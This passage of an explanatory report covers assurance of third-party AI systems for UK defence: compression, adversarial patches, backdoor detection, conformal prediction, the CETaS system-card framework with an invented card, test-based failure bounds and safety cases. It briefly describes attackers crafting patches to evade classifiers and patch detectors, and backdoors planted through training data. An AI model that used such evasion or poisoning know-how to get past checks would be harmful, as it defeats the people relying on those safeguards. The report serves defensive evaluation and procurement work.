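A certificate for a full-sized model does not automatically cover a compressed copy. If compression reduces the gap from 2 to 1.6 and raises the rate at which the gap can shrink from 4 to 5, the safe distance falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Compression could also have the opposite effect, which is why the Alan Turing Institute asked for a formal account of when it helps and when it harms. The institute also asked what makes an attack on one version work on the other.

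DARe researchers adapted a ship detector to run on board a satellite, so that operators would not have to wait hours for radar images to reach the ground. According to Resultsense (2025), the detector uses less than 10 watts and its accuracy is within 2–3% of larger systems. It is meant to find ships that have switched off their identity signals. The crews of such ships have a reason to deceive it, but the published figures do not cover resistance to attack.

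In the 2024 call, the institute also asked how to detect manipulated inputs. It had already done some work on spotting attacks from a model's inputs and outputs alone, and now wanted to know what more a defender could learn from inside the network, for instance from the activity of its neurons, which AICD researchers had used to detect backdoor triggers. It also asked whether tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that can describe networks made of on-off units, could show where a model is especially sensitive. The call gave no results on these questions. Attackers can also target any such detector, and Wang and colleagues point out that they can design new patches to get past a model trained to find patches.

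The closest DARe result on unfamiliar inputs comes from space monitoring. Researchers trained a model on the changing brightness of satellites seen through telescopes, then refined it with simulated data. According to the University of Strathclyde's *AI tool detects unusual satellite behaviour to improve space safety*, the model identified unusual brightness patterns 88% of the time and could tell a spinning satellite from a tumbling one. The university gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to know how many of the model's alerts would be worth an expert's time.

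### Measuring doubt with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* indicates how uncertain a model is by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. It chooses the set so that it contains the right answer at a stated rate. The method works with any model, however large, and requires no knowledge of the model's internal structure.

Suppose the analyst wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The analyst takes 99 labelled images that the classifier was not trained on. Each image's error score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label, so a lower score is better. The analyst uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold.

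The 90th score is the right threshold because adding a new image's score makes 100 scores in total. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 90 places and being at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the system returns every label for a new image with an error score of 0.7 or less, meaning every label the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.3. If "vehicle" gets a probability of 0.9, the set contains only "vehicle". If "vehicle" gets 0.6 and "no vehicle" gets 0.4, the set contains both, and the analyst knows to look at the picture.

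The 90% is an average over many images and many possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images, the true rate for a particular set typically varies by about 3 percentage points either way. More seriously, the average can hide failures on the images that matter most. If 900 of every 1,000 images show empty ground, the system could be right about all of those, wrong about the 100 that show vehicles, and still meet its target. Calibrating separately on images of vehicles would fix this, provided the analyst has enough of them.

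Dstl researchers have tried a related method on military imagery. Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) presented their slides, *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images*, at a conference in Milan. This is not Turing work, although the slides cite CETaS research on how too many false alarms frustrate analysts. The work was motivated by Tyche, a small British military satellite with limited capacity to process images and send them to the ground.

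Copley and colleagues used a small object detector that initially proposes thousands of boxes for each image, most of them wrong. Their method, conformal risk control, uses labelled images to set the cut-off score for keeping a box, so that an error such as the share of missed objects stays below a chosen limit on average. They tested limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on drone images, but 30%, 40% and 50% on satellite images. Even the strictest satellite setting would allow the system to miss three objects in ten. Conformal methods can reveal that a detector is weak but can't improve it. These detectors gave some real objects scores close to zero, so a stricter limit could mean keeping a great many false boxes.

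### When the guarantee fails

The argument about rank holds only if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. Suppose the analyst calibrated the classifier in summer and the unit then moves to a snowy region, where the correct label's error score exceeds 0.7 in 40% of images. The sets would then contain the right answer 60% of the time, although the stated rate is still 90%. New calibration images from the region would restore the guarantee, but someone has to label them, and images of enemy vehicles may be scarce when a campaign begins.

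An adversary is harder to handle because it chooses the image after the analyst has set the threshold. If a painted roof cuts the probability of "vehicle" to 0.05, that label's error score is 0.95 and the system leaves it out. The analyst then sees only "no vehicle", which looks like a confident answer. Recalibrating on painted lorries would help only until the adversary changed the pattern. With a Lipschitz bound, the analyst could in principle calculate how far an attack can move the score and raise the threshold to match. But if the bound were loose, nearly every set would contain both labels and the analyst would learn nothing.

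A system can also detect unfamiliar inputs directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from DAIS, a British-American research alliance separate from the Turing programme, describes classifiers trained to recognise when an image is unlike their training data. Their accuracy improved when they did not classify highly uncertain images. This method is better suited to the change from summer to snow than to an attack, since an attacker can look for a pattern that makes the classifier both wrong and confident.

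### From a model's doubt to an analyst's judgement

CETaS has studied how to communicate uncertainty when AI has contributed to an intelligence assessment. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which advises the prime minister, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned its report, published in April 2024. The report described AI as a critical tool for analysts and argued that failing to use it could undermine the value of their assessments, according to Carter (2024).

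The guarantees from conformal prediction are difficult to communicate. A 90% guarantee is the success rate over all images, most of which may show empty ground. The probability that a particular detection is a lorry can differ from 90%, because it also depends on how common lorries are in the area and what other intelligence suggests. British analysts could easily describe such a detection as "highly likely" to be correct on the strength of the guarantee alone, because that phrase means roughly 80% to 90% on their standard probability scale.

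AiTASHA, the project Richard Walters leads on prioritising data for analysts, also aims to recommend which new data to collect, according to *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*. Cardiff University, one of the partners, notes that gathering more intelligence can cause delay or increase risk, so the tool would need to judge whether the extra information is worth it. The team also plans to study human factors and ethics. So far, only the project's aims and funding are public.

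A tool like this would have to handle doubt well, because a person may never see the images it ranks low. If it ranked images by how likely they were to contain a vehicle, a successful patch would put the lorry's image at the bottom. Ranking them by the model's uncertainty would not help if the patch had also made the model confident. Analysts could partly guard against this by checking a random sample of low-ranked images. If they checked 2% of them, they would have a 2% chance of seeing any one hidden lorry, but over months they might notice that the model was missing vehicles.

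## Deciding whether the evidence justifies deployment

Accuracy tests, backdoor scans, certificates and conformal prediction each provide narrow evidence about the vehicle classifier. The buyer still has to decide whether the combined evidence is enough to justify deployment, usually while knowing far less about the system than the supplier does. The defence programme supported CETaS research on how national security bodies should make this decision.

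### The CETaS framework

Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, define assurance as the processes for evaluating and communicating, throughout a system's life, how far it meets three conditions. First, the system should do everything its supplier claims and "nothing it shouldn't do". Second, it should comply with established ethical principles and the values of the organisation using it, and third, it should be lawful and suit the particular use. The definition includes communication because the people who approve a system have rarely run the tests themselves.

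Between June and September 2023, Powell and Oswald reviewed the literature, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Their framework therefore reflects what practitioners thought they needed. Powell and Oswald did not test it on a real purchase, and their three case studies are hypothetical.

Researchers compared three ways to document an AI system. A model card is a short summary of one model. Developers already know the format, but they can fill it with opinions, and it may leave out safeguards elsewhere in the system. A system card covers all the components, but existing examples, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, had so little structure that readers could easily overlook what was missing. Argument-based assurance breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Engineers in safety-critical industries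 have long used it, but the documents are hard to write, review and compare.

Powell and Oswald combined these into a system card with fixed headings, and every claim on the card needs evidence. Ideally the supplier and the customer fill it in together. The customer alone covers the purpose and legal basis, while the supplier's help matters most for facts such as the origin of the training data. People who did not fill in the card then review it, and the contract requires the supplier to disclose what the reviewers need. The customer repeats the review on set dates and updates the card whenever the system changes.

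The template shows where evidence belongs but not how much is enough. Powell and Oswald proposed a short list of vetted methods with advice on choosing between them, but left compiling the list for later work. A single checklist for every system would make comparison easy, but some of its tests would not suit a given system's use. A long menu would be more flexible but would leave suppliers and officials unsure what to choose.

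### An invented system card

The card below follows the template's six parts. The supplier, the classifier and all the figures are invented.

| Part of the card | Invented entry | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Sorts drone images into "vehicle" and "no vehicle". Performance rated amber, supply chain red. | Read the red entry first. |
| Mission and legal compliance | One unit will use it to decide which images analysts view first. The unit may not use it to choose targets. A lawyer has confirmed the legal basis. | Accept. |
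| Supply chain | The supplier trained the model on 40,000 images. Source of the images: "commercially confidential". | Stop the purchase. |
| Performance and security | Found 285 of 300 vehicles in summer and 180 of 300 in snow. In 300 trials, no printed patch hid a vehicle that the model had otherwise found. The supplier has not tested the compressed version that will run on the drone. | Forbid use in snow. Test the compressed version. |
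| Ethical considerations | Analysts can see and overrule every label. The unit deletes images of private homes after 30 days. | Check the deletion records. |
| Iterative requirements | Review every six months and after each update. Analysts report missed vehicles. | Name the person who acts on the reports. |

The buyer can deal with most of the weak entries, for example by keeping the classifier out of snowy regions and testing the compressed version itself. But it cannot work out alone where the training images came from, and accuracy tests and scanners could both miss a backdoor planted through those images. Without the source, the buyer cannot tell who had a chance to tamper with the images, and it cannot search them or retrain the model on the ones it trusts. The buyer should not go ahead with the purchase until the supplier fills in this entry.

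Powell and Oswald do not go that far. A government interviewee called data provenance the "biggest issue" for AI from outside suppliers, but they leave open whether a refusal to reveal the source should be a red flag. If a supplier will not help, they would let the customer fill in what it can and then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A strict rule is reasonable for a classifier trained on 40,000 images that the supplier selected. It would be much harder to apply to a large language model, whose developer may not know the origin of every document, and it could rule out almost every such model on the market. The case for deploying a large language model therefore has to rely more on limits on what the model can do.

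Powell and Oswald suggest contract clauses that let an independent auditor inspect protected material in a secure setting, so that a supplier with a genuine trade secret does not have to publish it. Other clauses could require the supplier to record where each dataset came from, disclose its other customers, and save a copy of the system as it was when any harm occurred. They also consider warranties, but doubt that these can make up for incomplete knowledge in national security. Compensation after a failure would not have helped the buyer find a backdoor beforehand. Suppliers often have strong bargaining power, so an agency that wants a multinational's standard product may not get any of these terms.

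### Reviewers, and evidence of use

One interviewee proposed a board with technical, legal and ethical expertise to advise a senior official. Another thought people close to the task could best judge whether a system suits it. Agencies have few people with the right mix of skills, and a board may hesitate to take responsibility for a system that no member fully understands.

A summary of the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, written for the government's collection of assurance techniques, lists two limitations: the framework needs varied expertise and considerable organisational capacity, and it depends on suppliers who may not want to share everything. To address the lack of expertise, Powell and Oswald recommend training reviewers and users, and borrowing specialists from bodies such as the AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute).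 They rely mainly on the contract clauses to deal with reluctant suppliers.

They also warn that a weak review can become a rubber stamp. Some national security officials avoid the word "assurance" because it can give false confidence.

Their main recommendation was that agencies and suppliers try the framework on real systems, but there is little public sign that anyone has. The framework has attracted interest, however. The British government and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, list it in their catalogues of assurance tools, and the trade association techUK published an account of an event about it, Buckley and Tsolova's *Event Round-Up* (2024).

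*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a later CETaS paper (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), uses the framework's definition of assurance but describes no trial of its system card, even though Powell helped to scope and review the work. Its example of established practice is Bailo, GCHQ software that stores model cards and puts each one through a technical review and a policy review. An agency may have tried the 2024 card without disclosing the trial.

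### How far testing can support a decision

The invented card reports 300 patch trials without a failure. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The tests therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no trial fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 0.01% requires about 30,000.

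If the supplier flew the drone only ten times and took 30 nearly identical frames on each flight, the frames are not independent, and the result is closer to ten trials than 300. The upper bound for ten trials is about 26%.

The bound, like a conformal guarantee, fails when conditions change, so 300 trials in summer give no bound for operation in snow. Even a random sample can easily miss something rare. If 1 image in 1,000 contains a backdoor's trigger, 300 random images have a 74% chance of containing none. An attacker can also look for a patch unlike any that the testers tried, so 1% is not the probability that the next attack will succeed.

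In its 2024 call for proposals, the Alan Turing Institute said that test plans for AI systems drew on human best practice, with no good measure of how comprehensive they were. It asked what a set of tests can show about the general behaviour of a model that nobody can formally verify.

For the classifier, a tester could list the conditions that matter and count the combinations. Four seasons, five heights, three cameras and ten patch designs make 600 combinations. Bounding the failure rate at 1% for each combination would need 180,000 trials in total without a failure, and an attacker could still use a patch design that wasn't tested. Testers therefore have to choose the combinations that matter most, and the card should record which ones they left out.

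The call's question about whether test results survive changes to a model has a partial answer when the change is compression. The compressed classifier can be wrong only when the original is wrong or the two disagree, so:

failure rate of compressed model ≤ failure rate of original + rate of disagreement

If the buyer runs both versions on 3,000 independent images from the same conditions and the versions never disagree, the upper bound on disagreement is about 0.1%. The bound on failure then rises only from 1% to 1.1%. This new bound holds with at least 90% confidence, because it combines two 95% bounds. The images don't need labels, so this check takes much less work than a new accuracy test. But it does not cover a patch designed specifically for the compressed version, and it is less useful after fine-tuning, which is meant to change the model's answers.

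Testing a classifier alone may not be enough to justify deployment. Powell and Oswald cite a warning by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues that statistical guarantees may fail once developers combine components. For example, a detector that works well on full-sized images may do worse if other software on a drone crops them first.

### Arguing for safety without relying on a failed attack

A red team (testers who play the attacker) may fail because the system is secure, or because the team ran out of time. The Alan Turing Institute therefore asked for ways to "affirmatively argue for model safety" that do not depend on a red team failing. It also suggested giving red teams more information or access than a real attacker would have, which would make a failed attack stronger evidence that the system is secure.

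A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the classifier, the main claim might be that a successful patch can delay the discovery of a vehicle by no more than a day. The unit could support this by showing that the classifier only sets the order in which analysts view images, and that they examine every image within 24 hours. The claim then holds even for patches nobody has invented yet. It depends on staffing, which the unit can monitor, and on analysts looking carefully at images marked "no vehicle", which is harder to check.

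In safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general models, developers often argue that a model could not do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack, even when skilled testers try to make it do so. This argument is little use to someone buying a vehicle classifier, which is worth having only if it is capable. The buyer instead has to limit the harm that a wrong answer can cause. Once a frontier model has a dangerous ability, its safety case has to rest on safeguards, and attackers may find a way round them that testers missed.

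The buyer can borrow one useful idea from work on frontier models. The institute's call distinguished a "red line", a level of capability that signals much higher risk, from an earlier "yellow line". The gap between them allows time to add safeguards and leaves room for measurement error, including testers' failure to bring out everything a model can do. A unit using the classifier could set similar limits on the classifier's performance. If the classifier must find at least 80% of vehicles to be fit for use, the unit could investigate when checks show a fall to 87%.

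### Ministry of Defence rules

The Ministry of Defence's main policy on dependable AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, applies to object detection software for surveillance, so it would apply to the vehicle classifier. It also covers learning agents in command systems and language models in human resources, but not public search engines or predictive text on phones.

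Each organisation within the Ministry of Defence has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry says these officers make sure that their organisations have processes to show how they have addressed its ethical principles for AI. The ministry's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) lists preliminary guidance that it had made available internally, including a template model card, a framework for ethical risks and sets of assurance questions. Suppliers also need to see this guidance to collect the right evidence while they build a system.

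Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that JSP 936 had helped focus discussions about assurance but needed more detail. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (October 2026), Cole and Wilkinson were still calling for investment in guardrails such as mandatory testing. They put planned British spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030.

In September 2025, the Turing also published *Assuring AI-enabled uncrewed systems*, in which Anna Knack and colleagues looked for promising practice in defence. Karner and colleagues built on this study and cite it on internal model and system cards and on the serious consequences of errors. They do not report its methods or detailed findings, so their citations provide little evidence of how well the practices work.

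### The market for outside assurance

An organisation that lacks the skills to review a system can pay someone else to do it. Karner and colleagues studied this market with funding from an Imperial College London centre that works on economic competitiveness. Between August and October 2025 they reviewed published material and held 15 interviews with government representatives and companies. They also cite focus groups.

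The interviews showed large differences between organisations. One interviewee thought that national security bodies generally did assurance well. These bodies had adopted AI early, when there were few outside providers, and built their own teams. Interviewees described the armed forces' abilities as "nascent", with "pockets of excellence" in testing and legal review. Many police organisations were at an early stage and relied more on outsiders. For live facial recognition, the police commissioned tests of accuracy and bias from the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. Because there were so few interviews, these findings should be read as informed impressions rather than measurements of quality.

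Assurance companies often cannot see the training data or learn how a customer will use a system. Short contracts give them little reason to invest in defence work. Buyers struggle to tell good providers from bad ones because there is no certification scheme, and some assume any system the government has bought must already have passed its checks. Karner and colleagues recommend certification, training for buyers and clearer lists of the evidence suppliers must produce. They also point to government plans for a professional certification scheme and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

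techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues that a government that cannot itself identify a system's failures has to rely on the vendor. Hiring a testing company reduces this dependence, but the buyer still needs someone who can tell whether the company ran the right tests. One government interviewee hoped that the government would set the standard, industry would test against it and the government would then validate the result.

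### Does assurance slow adoption?

An interviewee told Karner and colleagues that some people in defence see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and value it less than delivery. Powell and Oswald acknowledge that assurance could slow procurement further and favour large companies that can afford the work. Delay can do harm in war, when an imperfect tool may still be better than the alternative.

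Karner and colleagues reply that good assurance speeds adoption by giving organisations confidence in a system and preventing failures when they deploy it. Their evidence is mostly interviewees' opinions. One interviewee cited a report that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had failed because of integration problems, but this does not show that assurance would have prevented the failures. They suggest getting better evidence by reviewing war games played with and without AI assurance.

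Starting early matters most where problems found late are expensive to fix. Before signing a contract for the invented classifier, the buyer can easily ask for the source of the training images. If the supplier refuses to disclose it once the classifier is in service, the buyer may have to replace or retrain the classifier. Repeated testing is a more serious burden. If the supplier updates the model every month and each update requires 3,000 new trials, the buyer must run 36,000 trials a year. Research on which results remain valid after an update could therefore save time as well as improve safety.

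Defence procurement would be slow even without assurance. Much of the funding for autonomous systems was not due until 2027, and one official told Karner and colleagues that buying models the same way as tanks would produce "one model a decade".
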